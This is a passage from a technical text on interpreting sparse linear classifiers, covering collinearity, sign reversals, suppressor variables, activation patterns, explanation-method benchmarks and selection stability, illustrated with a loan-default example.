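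More data therefore fixes only one of two problems. Sharma, Liu and colleagues (2026) had already separated them in an earlier study of a simulated glass, *Interpretability of linear regression models of glassy dynamics*. Variation between samples comes from limited data, while the alternation comes from correlations among the attributes and persists however large the sample is. In the large samples, the alternating weights are still correct as conditional associations, but they do not measure how much each attribute matters by itself, just as −0.77 did not for last month's credit use.

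A ridge penalty of 0.1 removed most of the alternation, and the signs of the weights then largely matched those of the simple correlations. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because as the penalty λ grows, the ridge weights approach the simple correlations divided by λ (R/λ), whatever the data.

Cross-validation cannot determine which strength to use for interpreting the weights, because it compares only predictions. On both datasets, test performance was nearly flat up to a strength of about 0.1 and then fell. Sharma and colleagues warn that the pattern of weights can change drastically within a range where performance barely changes, and see no fundamental reason to prefer one strength for interpretation. They suggest selecting fewer attributes instead. Sparse classifiers already do this, but when the candidate attributes are nearly interchangeable, the uncertainty is in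 which ones are selected rather than in their weights.

### Reversing a sign by adding an attribute

Last month's credit use has a weight of 0.4 on its own, but adding this month's use makes the weight negative. Hu and Yang (2026), in *Sign Hacking with Auxiliary Variable Exploration in the Age of Big Data*, ask whether someone could exploit this by searching for an attribute that reverses an inconvenient sign.

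We can treat the values of each attribute, and of the outcome, as an arrow with one coordinate per case. In the simplest situation, all the arrows lie in one plane, and if an attribute has a positive weight, adding a second attribute whose arrow lies between the first attribute's and the outcome's makes the first weight negative. Hu and Yang prove a more general result for linear regressions that do not fit perfectly. For any set of weights, there is a region of possible attributes that would reverse the signs of only those weights. With enough sufficiently varied candidates, the chance of finding such an attribute approaches certainty. Removing the added attribute from the model restores the original signs.

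The search is much harder with larger samples. In one simulation, both attributes had positive true weights, and the searcher tried up to 100 million columns of random noise to reverse the first weight but not the second. With 20 cases, true weights of 0.2 and a correlation of 0.1 between the attributes, the search always succeeded. With 100 cases and true weights of 0.5, it never succeeded at correlations of 0.1 or 0.5, and it succeeded 11% of the time at 0.9. The reversed weight was statistically significant in fewer than 1% of reversals.

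Real candidate attributes can change a weight more than noise can, because they correlate with the attributes already in the model. Hu and Yang used gene-expression measurements from the eyes of 120 rats. In a regression with 16 control genes, the gene of interest had a weight of −0.018. They searched 19,007 other measurements and found one that changed the weight to 0.214, significant at the 10% level. The new model also scored better on a standard criterion for comparing models. However, the original weight had a standard error of 0.119, so the data had never shown that it was negative. A search can thus produce an apparent effect where there was none, which is easier than overturning a well-established one.

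Signs also reverse without any intent to deceive. Hu and Yang cite a 2004 analysis of economic growth by Sala-i-Martin and colleagues, which drew on nearly 89 million regressions. Half of its 18 leading attributes had the opposite sign in more than 2% of draws. Sparse fitting adds and removes attributes as the penalty changes, so the sign of a weight can depend on which other attributes are in the formula.

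To detect deliberate reversals, Hu and Yang suggest checking whether automatic selection methods would have chosen the suspicious attribute. In 50 repeated runs on the rat data, the lasso and two related methods never selected any of the attributes that Hu and Yang's search had found to cause reversals. An analyst who adds an attribute by hand should therefore also publish the weights without it. The most direct test is to refit the formula on new data, where an attribute chosen for a chance pattern is unlikely to have the same effect.

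### No ranking satisfies all three requirements

People often turn the weights into a ranking of attributes by importance. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that when attributes are collinear, no such ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A faithful ranking orders attributes by their importance in the model it describes. A stable ranking is the same for every model in the class under study, such as all the models a lender might get by refitting. A complete ranking places one attribute above the other in every pair.

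The proof of the core result assumes only that, for any two attributes in a correlated group, some model in the class ranks the first higher and another ranks the second higher. Suppose a complete ranking puts this month's credit use above last month's. If the ranking is stable, it must keep that order for every model. But last month's use matters more in at least one model, and a faithful ranking of that model must put it above this month's. A complete ranking therefore cannot be both stable and faithful. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof with the program Lean.

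Caraker and colleagues show that the proof's assumption holds for smooth losses when the two attributes have equal true weights. Some models within any permitted increase in loss, however small, favour one attribute and some favour the other. The same argument works for two uncorrelated attributes of exactly equal importance. Correlation widens the range of weights that fit almost equally well. In linear regression, the range for the difference between the two weights is about 4.5 times as wide at a correlation of 0.95 as at zero. The analyst can report the range for each weight as an interval.

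Two correlated attributes can keep the same order in repeated fits if one is more important than the other. In loan data from Lending Club, borrowers' age and the length of their credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age contributed about three times as much to the predictions, and their order did not change. In a breast cancer dataset, two measurements of the size of cell nuclei had a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance, and they swapped places 48% of the time, so their order was almost random.

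Both results come from boosted trees, which can change with the random seed used in training. A lasso logistic regression normally has a single solution for a given dataset and penalty, so running it again produces the same ranking. Caraker and colleagues exempt deterministic procedures like this from their claim that the conflict is inevitable. The exemption no longer applies once the lender refits the model on new applicants or changes the penalty.

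A change in the ranking can alter the reasons that declined applicants receive. Caraker and colleagues trained 25 boosted-tree models on simulated loan applications with five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus. For 43% of the 6,602 declined applicants, the main reason depended on which model the lender used.

The paper also estimates how unequally different models treat correlated attributes, but these estimates need much stronger assumptions than the core proof. For boosted trees, it assumes a value for how often each attribute appears in the trees, and it assumes that importance is proportional to this count. The dominant attribute should then be 1/(1 − r²) times as important as the others, or 5.3 times when the correlation r is 0.9. With trees three levels deep, the measured ratio of appearances was only 1.3.

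The paper claims that the ratio for the lasso is infinite at any positive correlation because, it says, the lasso keeps exactly one attribute from each correlated group. The credit-use example contradicts this. If the correlation between the two months were 0.5 instead of 0.95, the lasso at strength 0.1 would keep both, with weights of 0.33 and 0.13. The impossibility result does not depend on either estimate.

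### Checks to make before reading the weights

The analyst should start with the correlation matrix of all the candidate attributes, including those the classifier dropped. If the lasso kept this month's credit use and dropped last month's, a matrix of only the kept attributes would omit the correlation between them. Caraker and colleagues group attributes whose absolute correlation is above 0.5, though this cutoff is only a convention. Pairwise correlations can also understate the dependence among three or more attributes. For example, if total debt is the sum of secured and unsecured debt, any two of the three determine the third exactly. Yet if secured and unsecured debt are independent and have equal variance, each has a correlation of only 0.71 with the total.

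The variance inflation factor (VIF) detects such combinations. The analyst uses linear regression to predict each attribute from all the others and calculates

VIF = 1 / (1 − share of the attribute's variance that the others explain)

The variance inflation factor (VIF) is how many times larger the variance of an attribute's weight is than it would be without collinearity. For the debt example it is infinite. For the two months of credit use it is 10.3, so the standard errors are about 3.2 times as large. In the superconductor data, one attribute based on atomic radius had a VIF of about 10,000 and one of the largest weights. For a logistic regression, the usual VIF is an approximation, because it gives every case the same importance.

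A common rule treats a VIF above 10 as severe, but signs can still mislead at lower values. In the credit-use example, last month's weight turns negative once the correlation between the months passes 0.8, where the VIF is only 2.8. The VIF also measures uncertainty, which a penalty can reduce without changing the sign. Sharma and colleagues prove that under ridge with penalty strength λ, the usual generalisation of the VIF cannot exceed 1/(4λ), so a strength of 0.025 is enough to keep it at or below 10. At a strength of 0.1, the generalised VIF in the example is 1.3, yet last month's weight is still negative.

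The analyst should therefore also compare the sign of each weight with the sign of the attribute's simple association with the class, which is positive if the attribute's average is higher in the positive class. A mismatch is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove a mistake. The weight may describe a real conditional relationship, like the recent fall in credit use, or the attribute may be a suppressor that cancels noise in another attribute. Matching signs don't prove that a weight is reliable either, since a strong ridge penalty produces them automatically.

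Refitting with one attribute of the pair removed helps distinguish these cases. Without last month's use, the weight on this month's falls from 1.23 to 0.5, and the variance explained falls from 31% to 25%. Without this month's use, the weight on last month's changes from −0.77 to 0.4, and the variance explained falls to 16%. Neither month can replace the pair, because the change between them also helps predict late payment. If either attribute alone predicted held-out cases almost as well as the pair, the two would be interchangeable for prediction, and the lender could keep the one that is cheaper to collect or easier to verify and name the other in the documentation as an alternative.

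When correlated attributes stay in the formula, their combined contribution is often more reliable than the separate ones. In the table of penalties, the individual weights differ widely, but their sum, which is the effect of raising both attributes by one standard deviation, stays between 0.37 and 0.46. A borrower who is one standard deviation above average in both months has contributions of 1.23 and −0.77, which the lender can report as a total of 0.46 for credit use. The lender should add the signed contributions, because adding their sizes would give 2.00 and greatly exaggerate the importance of credit use. Caraker and colleagues also recommend reporting the total for a correlated group and stating that the order within it is unstable, which makes the explanation less complete but more stable.

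The lender can also combine the attributes in each group before fitting. If it replaces the two monthly figures with their average and the change between them, the new attributes are uncorrelated. Without a penalty, their standardised weights are 0.46 and 0.32, and the predictions are the same as before. A lasso of strength 0.1 now keeps both attributes, with weights of 0.36 and 0.22. On the monthly figures, it dropped last month's use and lost the information about the change.

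## Finding attributes that have weight but no association with the class

Both months of credit use were associated with late payment, and the only difficulty was how the fit divided the weight between them. A classifier can also put a large weight on an attribute that has no association with the class at all. Suppose one attribute mixes a useful signal with noise, and a second contains only that noise:

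x₁ = signal + noise

x₂ = noise

In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) give the example of two channels in a brain recording. One channel, x₁, picks up the brain activity of interest and the heartbeat, and the other, x₂, picks up only the heartbeat. The best weights are 1 and −1, because x₁ − x₂ recovers the brain activity exactly. Since the weights are equally large, a reader could easily conclude that both channels contain the brain activity.

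An attribute like x₂ is a suppressor. It predicts nothing by itself, but it lets the classifier cancel noise in another attribute. The lender's classifier could have one too. Suppose holiday shopping raises everyone's credit use by 10 percentage points in December, but December applicants default as often as others. Shopping then adds 0.04 × 10 = 0.4 to every December score. A yes-or-no attribute for December applications, with a weight of −0.4, cancels this increase. Its negative weight could be misread as evidence that December applicants are safer.

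### A Gaussian example

In the second example from Haufe and colleagues, both attributes are normally distributed and the two classes are equally common, with means (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0). Within each class, x₁ has variance 1.02, x₂ has variance 0.15, and their covariance is −0.30. Since x₂ has the same distribution in both classes, it carries no information about the class. Its correlation with the class in their sample was 0.04, which is due to chance.

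For normally distributed classes with the same covariance matrix Σ, linear discriminant analysis gives the best possible weights:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the class means, which differ by (3, 0). The determinant of Σ is 1.02 × 0.15 − 0.30² = 0.063, so

w = (0.15 × 3, 0.30 × 3) / 0.063 = (7.1, 14.3)

These weights are proportional to (1, 2). The attribute with no information about the class gets twice the weight of the informative one.

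The factor of 2 comes from the noise. Within a class, when x₂ is one unit higher, x₁ is on average 0.30/0.15 = 2 units lower. Adding 2x₂ to x₁ cancels this part of the noise and reduces the variance within each class from 1.02 to 0.42, while the class means stay 3 apart.

| Score | Correlation with the class | Cases misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.83 | 7% |
| x₂ | 0.04 | 50% |
| x₁ + 2x₂ | 0.92 | 1% |

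Standardising makes the suppressor, x₂, less prominent because it varies much less than x₁. The standardised weight of x₂ is 0.43 times that of x₁. With one informative attribute and one suppressor, this ratio cannot exceed 1, but it approaches 1 when the noise is much larger than the signal and the two attributes share nearly all of the noise.

### From weights to an activation pattern

Haufe and colleagues explain the problem by distinguishing two kinds of model. A backward model, such as a classifier, calculates the quantity of interest from the attributes. A forward model describes how each attribute arises from the quantity of interest plus noise. People often read the weights of a backward model as if they came from a forward one.

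Every linear classifier has exactly one matching forward model. Let x be the list of attributes and s the score, both measured from their averages. The forward model is

x = a s + ε

where the noise ε is uncorrelated with the score. Taking the covariance of both sides with s removes the noise and leaves Cov(x, s) = a Var(s). Because s = wᵀx, the covariance on the left equals Σₓw, where Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the attributes over all cases. Therefore

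a = Σₓ w / Var(s), with Var(s) = wᵀ Σₓ w

The list a is the activation pattern. Its entry for an attribute is the average difference in that attribute between cases whose scores differ by one unit.

In the Gaussian example, the distance between the class means adds 1.5² = 2.25 to the variance of x₁, for a total of 3.27. With weights of 1 and 2, the two entries of Σₓw are

3.27 × 1 − 0.30 × 2 = 2.67

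−0.30 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 = 0

The variance of the score is 1 × 2.67 + 2 × 0 = 2.67, so the pattern is (1, 0), which correctly shows that only x₁ varies with the class. The weights of 1 and −1 in the first example also give the same pattern.

For linear discriminant analysis, the pattern is always proportional to the difference between the class means, so an analyst could get the same answer by subtracting one mean from the other, without fitting a classifier. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that in this case the pattern adds nothing to an analysis of one attribute at a time. For logistic regression, the pattern is only approximately proportional to the difference in means.

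### What the pattern assumes and leaves out

A poor classifier can give a misleading pattern. If an analyst drops x₂ and uses x₁ alone as the score, the weights are 1 and 0, and the pattern is (3.27, −0.30)/3.27, or (1, −0.09). The suppressor x₂ now has a nonzero entry because the score still contains the noise that x₂ measures, even though the classifier does not use x₂ and x₂ is unrelated to the class. Haufe and colleagues therefore recommend checking how accurately the classifier predicts new cases before interpreting its pattern. Comparing each attribute directly with the true class avoids the problem, but the result then describes the data and not the classifier.

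Covariance also measures only linear relationships. If defaulters and repayers had the same average income but defaulters' incomes were more spread out, income would be associated with default, but its entry could still be zero. Like raw weights, the entries are in the attributes' units. Dividing by the standard deviations turns them into correlations with the score, but noise in an attribute lowers its correlation even when the signal in it is just as strong.

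Nobody can use the pattern to calculate a score or work out which change would reverse a decision. The pattern is also not sparse. The lender's classifier gives income a weight of zero, but income has a negative entry in the pattern if poorer applicants use more of their credit. If two separate causes of default usually occur together, the pattern for one will include attributes that reflect only the other.

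### Why sparse fitting keeps suppressors

Sparse fitting removes attributes that improve the predictions too little, so it can keep a suppressor, which can improve them a great deal. Suppose an analyst standardises the attributes in the Gaussian example, codes the classes as +1 and −1, and fits a linear regression with a lasso penalty. A strong penalty keeps x₂ out because x₂ has no correlation with the class. But once x₁ has a weight, the noise in x₁ becomes part of the prediction error, and x₂ correlates with that noise. The lasso therefore keeps x₂ at any penalty strength below about 0.25. At a strength of 0.1, the weights of x₁ and x₂ are 0.84 and 0.26.

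When the number of attributes is limited, the best classifier can include a suppressor instead of an informative attribute. In the same regression, x₁ alone explains 69% of the variance in the class, and adding the suppressor x₂ raises this to 84%. Adding instead a third attribute that has a correlation of 0.3 with the class, and none with x₁ or x₂, would raise it only to 78%. With a limit of two attributes, the best classifier therefore uses x₁ and x₂.

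The penalty also distorts the pattern. At a lasso strength of 0.1, the standardised pattern is 1.24 for x₁ and −0.17 for x₂. Refitting the classifier on both attributes without the penalty returns the x₂ value to zero, which is another reason to refit before interpreting a sparse classifier.

If an analyst believes only a few attributes carry the signal, Haufe and colleagues suggest applying the lasso penalty to the pattern a instead of the weights. The signal a classifier extracts may be present in many attributes even if the classifier has few nonzero weights, or in only one attribute even if it has many.

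*The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) examines another possible remedy, transforming the attributes before fitting so that they are uncorrelated. This is less attractive for a sparse classifier because each transformed attribute is usually a mixture of all the original ones. A formula with three weights might still need every input.

In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe and colleagues grant that sparsity leaves fewer attributes to investigate. The lender can check three attributes for suppression much more easily than 404.

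### Tests on data with a known signal

Researchers can test these claims on artificial data, where they decide which attributes carry the signal. For their 2013 paper, Haufe and colleagues generated 100 datasets of 1,000 cases, each with 64 attributes in an 8 × 8 grid. The signal appeared in the upper and lower left corners, and a much stronger distractor, unrelated to the class, appeared in the upper left and upper right. They measured how closely several quantities matched the true pattern of the signal.

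| Quantity | Correlation with the true pattern |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression weights, no penalty | 0.44 |
| Logistic regression weights, L1 penalty | 0.65 |
| Logistic regression weights, squared penalty | 0.76 |
| Each attribute's correlation with the class | 0.87 |
| Each attribute's covariance with the class, and activation patterns | 0.96 to 0.99 |

The L1 penalty did better than no penalty but worse than the squared penalty. All three sets of weights included large values in the upper right corner, which contained only the distractor. These values were so stable across datasets that they would have passed a significance test. An attribute whose weight has a small p-value can therefore still be a suppressor.

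In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2023), Wilming, Budding and colleagues used nearly the same design to compare popular explanation methods. They fitted logistic regressions at five signal strengths and calculated each method's AUC for ranking pixels with signal above pixels without it. At the highest strength, where the classifiers were almost always right, activation patterns came close to a perfect score, LIME and permutation importance stayed near 0.6, and SHAP was in between. Permutation importance, which measures how much worse a classifier predicts after one attribute's values are shuffled among the cases, even gave the distractor's own corner more importance than the signal's own corner.

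The design favours activation patterns, because the data follow a linear forward model and the correct answer is the set of pixels associated with the class. A method that reported exactly what the classifier computes would score badly. The result shows how often people would be wrong if they treated importance scores as evidence of association, but not that the other methods misdescribe the classifier.

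Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, extended the tests to harder problems. They generated sets of 40,000 images, each 64 × 64 pixels and containing a T-shaped figure, an L-shaped figure or both. The backgrounds were independent noise, smoothed noise or photographs. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels similar, so pixels outside the figure can act as suppressors for pixels inside it. In the linear task, logistic regression classified 90% of images correctly with independent noise and 100% with smoothed noise, even though the signal was weaker with smoothed noise. The classifiers evidently made good use of the background.

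Clark and colleagues tested sixteen explanation methods on logistic regression and two kinds of neural network. In most cases the explanations were worse with smoothed backgrounds. In two of the tasks with these backgrounds, a simple edge detector that ignores the classifier found the figures better than nearly all the methods. Sharp-edged figures are unusually easy for an edge detector to find, so this result may not carry over to other images.

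### PatternLocal

The activation pattern is a single list for the whole classifier, and it requires a linear score. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, adapted it to individual decisions by nonlinear models. Their method, PatternLocal, first fits a linear model around one case, as LIME does. It then calculates an activation pattern for that linear model, giving more influence to data close to the case:

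a = Cov(x, s) / (Var(s) + λ)

Here s is the score of the local linear model, and λ is a penalty that stabilises the estimate.

Gjølbye and colleagues prove on a small example that this gives a suppressor a value of exactly zero, but the proof uses the covariances of the whole dataset. In a very small neighbourhood, the attributes are almost uncorrelated and equally variable, so the pattern becomes nearly proportional to the local weights and the suppressor gets a nonzero value again. The size of the neighbourhood is therefore crucial. In the tests, they chose it by comparing explanations with the known answer on a separate set of images, which nobody could do with real data. They tuned LIME in the same way, but PatternLocal had more settings to adjust.

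On the XAI-TRIS images, PatternLocal clearly outperformed the other methods in the nonlinear tasks, except that edge detectors did as well or better when the figures moved and rotated against a smoothed background. As Gjølbye and colleagues increased the proportion of smoothed noise in one task, the other methods got worse while PatternLocal stayed stable, which is good evidence that it deals with suppressors.

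The results were less clear on brain scans with artificial lesions. A neural network had to tell compact lesions from irregular ones in 128 × 128 pixel images. Gjølbye and colleagues measured how much of the importance lay outside the lesions and how far the importance would have to move to match them, as a fraction of the largest possible distance. Lower values are better for both. They report results for all regions of the scan and for only those with an importance above 0.9, where the maximum is 1. Integrated gradients, one of the methods compared, adds up a network's sensitivity to each pixel between a blank image and the actual one.

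| Method | Distance, all regions | Outside lesions, all regions | Distance, top regions | Outside lesions, top regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 97% | 0.102 | 83% |
| LIME | 0.171 | 97% | 0.196 | 98% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 89% | 0.166 | 54% |
| Laplace edge detector | 0.131 | 96% | 0.185 | 100% |

Across all regions, PatternLocal did worse than integrated gradients and the edge detector. In the top regions, it improved on LIME and had the shortest distance, but 83% of its importance lay outside the lesions, compared with 54% for integrated gradients, whose results varied greatly between scans. Gjølbye and colleagues also applied PatternLocal to EEG recordings of people imagining movements. They found the explanations physiologically plausible, but there is no known correct answer to check them against.

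### Whether a suppressor is important

The formula uses x₂, but x₂ is not associated with the class. Wilming and colleagues argue that only attributes associated with the class should count as important. Haufe and colleagues make this a formal requirement for explanation methods, called the statistical association property. Their argument is about how people use the results. For example, a disease may be equally common in men and women but have a blood marker whose normal level differs by sex. A classifier that corrects the marker for sex will put weight on sex, and a clinician may wrongly conclude that sex affects the risk of the disease.

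The opposing view is that the classifier does use the suppressor, so a truthful description has to include it. Shuffling the values of x₂ among the cases in the Gaussian example would raise the error rate from 1% to 12%, which is worse than the 7% for x₁ alone, because x₂ would then add noise instead of cancelling it. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) shows mathematically that permutation importance assigns importance to a suppressor in such cases, while the activation pattern does not. Some definitions of importance require this. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) quotes one by Covert, Lundberg and Lee, who equate an attribute's importance with "how much predictive power it provides to the model".

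Haufe and colleagues accept that removing a suppressor makes predictions worse. But they question whether a classifier "uses" the noise when its score, x₁ − x₂, stays the same however large the noise is. Much of this disagreement depends on whether the month changes only on the form or in reality. In November, the lender declines the applicant with 60% credit use, who has a score of −1.2 and a risk of 23%. If a clerk marks the form "December" by mistake, the score falls to −1.6 and the risk to 17%, and the lender accepts. If the same person really applies in December, holiday shopping also raises their recorded credit use to 70%. The two changes cancel, so the score stays at −1.2 and the lender declines. The weight correctly predicts the effect of the clerk's mistake, while the activation pattern correctly shows that December applicants do not have higher or lower scores on average.

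Conditional Shapley values do not settle the dispute, although Chen and colleagues describe them as true to the data. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, imagine a test for diabetes in patients who have eaten breakfast. Blood glucose is 85, plus 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise with a standard deviation of 10. Diabetes affects 15% of patients, whatever they ate. A reading of 130 then means a 21% risk after 60 grams of carbohydrate but a 97% risk after 30 grams, because a smaller breakfast explains less of the glucose. Learning that a patient ate a large breakfast doesn't change the estimated risk unless we already know the glucose, in which case it lowers the estimate. The conditional Shapley value for carbohydrate averages these two effects, so a large breakfast appears to protect against diabetes. Martin and Haufe's remedy requires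 a diagram of what causes what.

Testing attributes one at a time can miss important ones. Suppose a case is in the positive class whenever two coins land on the same side. Neither coin alone is associated with the class, but together they determine it. A linear classifier can represent this rule if it includes the product of the two coins as an attribute. With heads coded as 1 and tails as 0, the score is proportional to 1 − 2x₁ − 2x₂ + 4x₁x₂, up to a shift in the intercept. Each coin has a weight but no association with the class, yet neither is merely a noise canceller. The association requirement therefore works best for formulas without products.

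Each side is right about a different question, and a third question matters to anyone who wants to drop an attribute.

| Question | How to answer it | Answer for x₂ in the Gaussian example |
|---|---|---|
| Does the formula use the recorded value? | Read the weight | Yes, its weight is twice that of x₁ |
| Is the attribute associated with the class? | Compare the classes | No |
| Would a refitted classifier do worse without it? | Refit and test on new cases | Yes, 7% errors instead of 1% |

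A developer who wants to remove unneeded inputs has to ask the third question, and a scientist looking for signs of a disease has to ask the second. A regulator who finds a weight on sex in a hiring classifier has to ask more than the first question because, as Haufe and colleagues point out, the classifier may use that weight to exploit a link between sex and job performance or to remove an irrelevant effect of sex from another attribute. Similarly, *Feature salience* (2026) notes that a classifier may use a watermark on an image only to cancel noise, without having learned to treat the watermark as a sign of the class.

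Comparing class averages, which reveals mismatched signs, also helps the lender find suppressors. The averages will rarely be identical, since with 1,000 cases chance alone typically produces a correlation of about 0.03. If the difference could be due to chance but the weight is not small, the lender should refit without the attribute and compare the predictions on held-out applicants. If they get worse, the attribute is probably a suppressor and worth keeping. The lender could then describe the December attribute in the documentation as "corrects credit use for holiday shopping", so that nobody reads its weight of −0.4 as evidence that December applicants are safer.

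## Testing whether the selected attributes would be selected again

The lender's formula includes the December attribute because the fit to one particular sample of applicants kept it. A fit to another sample might drop it or add income. The support is therefore an estimate, like the weights, and varies from sample to sample. Analysts rarely have a second sample, so they imitate one by resampling the cases they already have.

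### Selection frequencies and sign flips

In the bootstrap, the analyst draws a random sample with replacement, the same size as the original data, so some cases appear several times and others not at all. The analyst then chooses λ and fits the classifier again from the start, recording the sign of every weight. This is repeated several hundred times. An attribute's selection frequency is the share of samples in which its weight was not zero, and its sign-flip rate is the share in which its weight had the opposite sign to its average.

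Suppose the lender gets these results.

| Attribute | Positive weight | Zero | Negative weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit limit in use | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Missed payments | 97% | 3% | 0% |
| Years in present job | 1% | 30% | 69% |
| Income | 2% | 60% | 38% |

The classifier reliably selects credit use and missed payments, but it drops time in the job in three samples out of ten. Income's weight of zero is also uncertain, since the weight is nonzero in four samples out of ten. These frequencies are not probabilities that an attribute matters, and a weaker penalty would generally raise them.

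Real selections can be much less stable. Schemet, Groll and Friedrich-Welz (2026), in *Selection instability and coefficient uncertainty in Cox modelling after Lasso selection*, used a lasso to model the timing of events in 144 breast cancer patients from the activity of 70 genes, and it selected four genes. They then simulated outcomes for 500 samples, using a model in which only those four genes mattered. The lasso selected one of the four in 78% of the samples and another in 49%, but it selected exactly the correct four in only 0.6%.

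Checking whether the whole list recurs is a strict test, because every selected attribute must be selected again and no others can be. If each of the other 66 genes independently had a 5% chance of selection, at least one would join the list in 97% of samples. The analyst learns more from how often each attribute is selected.

Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Limited Structural Reliability in Public Educational Prediction Benchmarks*, measured how often weights changed sign in three education datasets. They fitted a linear regression to each of 100 random selections of 80% of the students. The regression had no penalty, so it kept every attribute, and only the sizes and signs of the weights could vary. In the largest dataset, with 32,593 students, none of the ten largest weights changed sign. The table gives some of the largest weights in the two smaller datasets.

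| Dataset | Attribute | Average weight | Standard deviation | Sign-flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCI Student (649 students) | Past failures | −0.862 | 0.063 | 0% |
| UCI Student | Father's education | 0.199 | 0.086 | 4% |
| UCI Student | Weekday alcohol use | −0.202 | 0.097 | 3% |
| Higher Ed (145 students) | Type of accommodation | 0.300 | 0.109 | 2% |

These rates make the weights look more stable than they are, because any two fits share most of their students. When each fit uses a fraction f of the cases, the variance of a weight across fits is roughly (1 − f)/f times its variance across new full-size samples. For f = 0.8 this factor is a quarter, so the true standard errors are about twice the standard deviations in the table. The weight on alcohol use is therefore about one standard error from zero. If its average across fits is the true weight, a new sample would reverse its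 sign about 15% of the time, not 3%.

Stable signs also don't guarantee that a model works on other data. In the Higher Ed data, none of the ten largest weights changed sign in more than 2% of the resampled fits, yet the model predicted grades in courses left out of the fit far less accurately than using the average grade as every prediction. Resampling reproduces the mix of courses already in the data, so it can't test the model on a new mix.

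### Stability selection

Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, turned selection frequencies into a method with a guarantee:

1. Draw half the cases at random, without replacement. At f = ½ the factor above equals 1, so half-samples vary about as much as new full samples.
2. Start with a penalty so strong that every weight is zero, and lower it until q attributes have entered.
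3. Repeat this about 100 times and calculate how often each attribute entered.
4. Keep the attributes whose frequency is at least a threshold t, such as 0.9.

If p is the number of candidate attributes (not a probability here), the expected number of false selections is at most

q² / ((2t − 1)p)

With q = 20, t = 0.9 and p = 1,000, this is 400/800 = 0.5.

The proof compares the two halves of each random split. If the lasso is no worse than guessing and treats all noise attributes alike, it selects a given noise attribute on one half with probability at most q/p, or 2%. The halves contain different cases, so it selects the attribute on both with probability at most 0.02² = 0.0004. An attribute with a selection frequency of 0.9 is missing from each half in 10% of splits, so it must be selected on both halves in at least 80% of them. For a noise attribute, that share averages at most 0.0004,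 so the probability that it reaches 0.8 is at most 0.0004/0.8 = 0.0005. With up to 1,000 noise attributes, the expected number of false selections is therefore at most 0.5.

The bound is most useful when there are many candidates. For the 404 DNA attributes that Saveliev and colleagues reduced to ten, q = 10 and t = 0.9 would give a bound of 0.31 false selections. With only 20 candidates and q = 4, the bound is 1, which offers little assurance for such a short list. Lowering q tightens the bound, but *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) advises making q large enough that every attribute that matters can be selected.

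The proof requires noise attributes to be interchangeable, which real ones rarely are. Meinshausen and Bühlmann therefore tested the bound on two real sets of attributes with simulated outcomes, setting it at 2.5 false selections. The average number of false selections stayed close to or below that level, and the method found almost as many true attributes as a cross-validated lasso, with far fewer false ones. A later version, in *Variable selection with error control* (2011), drops both assumptions. Its bound applies to the number of selected attributes that the lasso would rarely select on a half-sample, and these are not necessarily the noise attributes.

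Two nearly interchangeable attributes can both miss the threshold because the lasso selects one in some samples and the other in others. If it selects this month's and last month's credit use in half the samples each, neither reaches the 0.9 threshold, although it may select at least one of them in every sample. The lender should also count how often the lasso selects at least one member of such a group.

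### When the lasso finds the right attributes

Stability selection removes attributes that enter by luck, but a lasso can select the same wrong attribute in almost every sample. Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, worked out when this happens in linear regression. Suppose only some attributes have nonzero weights in the true model. Use these relevant attributes to predict an irrelevant one by linear regression, and add up the resulting weights, reversing the sign of any that belongs to an attribute with a negative true weight. The irrepresentable condition requires this total to be less than 1 in size for every irrelevant attribute k:

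|c_kᵀ C⁻¹ s| < 1

Here C contains the correlations among the relevant attributes, c_k contains their correlations with attribute k, and s contains the signs of their true weights (+1 or −1). If the condition holds, a suitable penalty selects exactly the relevant attributes as the sample grows. If a total exceeds 1, no penalty does so reliably, however large the sample.

In Zhao and Yu's example, x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated and relevant, and the irrelevant attribute is

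x₃ = ⅔x₁ + ⅔x₂ + ⅓ noise

The condition fails if the true weights are 2 and 3, because the total is 4/3, but it holds if they are −2 and 3, because the total is −2/3 + 2/3 = 0.

This happens because a penalty of strength λ shrinks the weights of the relevant attributes, which leaves each attribute with an association of size λ with the prediction error. When both true weights are positive, x₃ inherits two-thirds of each association, for a total of 4λ/3, which is above the λ needed to enter the model. With unlimited data and λ = 0.1, the fitted weights are 1.7, 2.7 and 0.3, although the weight of x₃ should be zero. When the true weights have opposite signs, the two inherited associations cancel and x₃ is not selected.

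The condition becomes harder to meet as more attributes matter. Zhao and Yu generated 1,000 random correlation matrices for 32 attributes, in which most correlations were below 0.2. The condition held for 83% of them with four relevant attributes, 22% with eight and 1.3% with sixteen. An analyst cannot check it directly, because it depends on which attributes are relevant, which the analyst doesn't know. The condition always holds if every correlation is below 1/(2m − 1), where m is the number of relevant attributes, but for m = 10 that limit is only 0.05.

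For logistic regression, *High-Dimensional Graphical Model Selection Using ℓ₁-Regularized Logistic Regression* (2008) applies a similar condition to the Fisher information matrix, which gives the most weight to cases with a risk near 50%. *Fast high-dimensional mean testing via logistic regression* (2026) still relies on such a condition, but notes that the adaptive lasso can do without it. The adaptive lasso applies a smaller penalty to attributes that had large weights in a first fit, so it shrinks those weights less.

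Meinshausen and Bühlmann's remedy is to randomly vary the penalty on each attribute in every repetition. In their example, an irrelevant attribute has a correlation above 0.5 with each of two relevant ones, and the ordinary lasso always selects it. With random penalties, the lasso selects it much less often but still selects the relevant attributes almost every time.

### False selections early on the path

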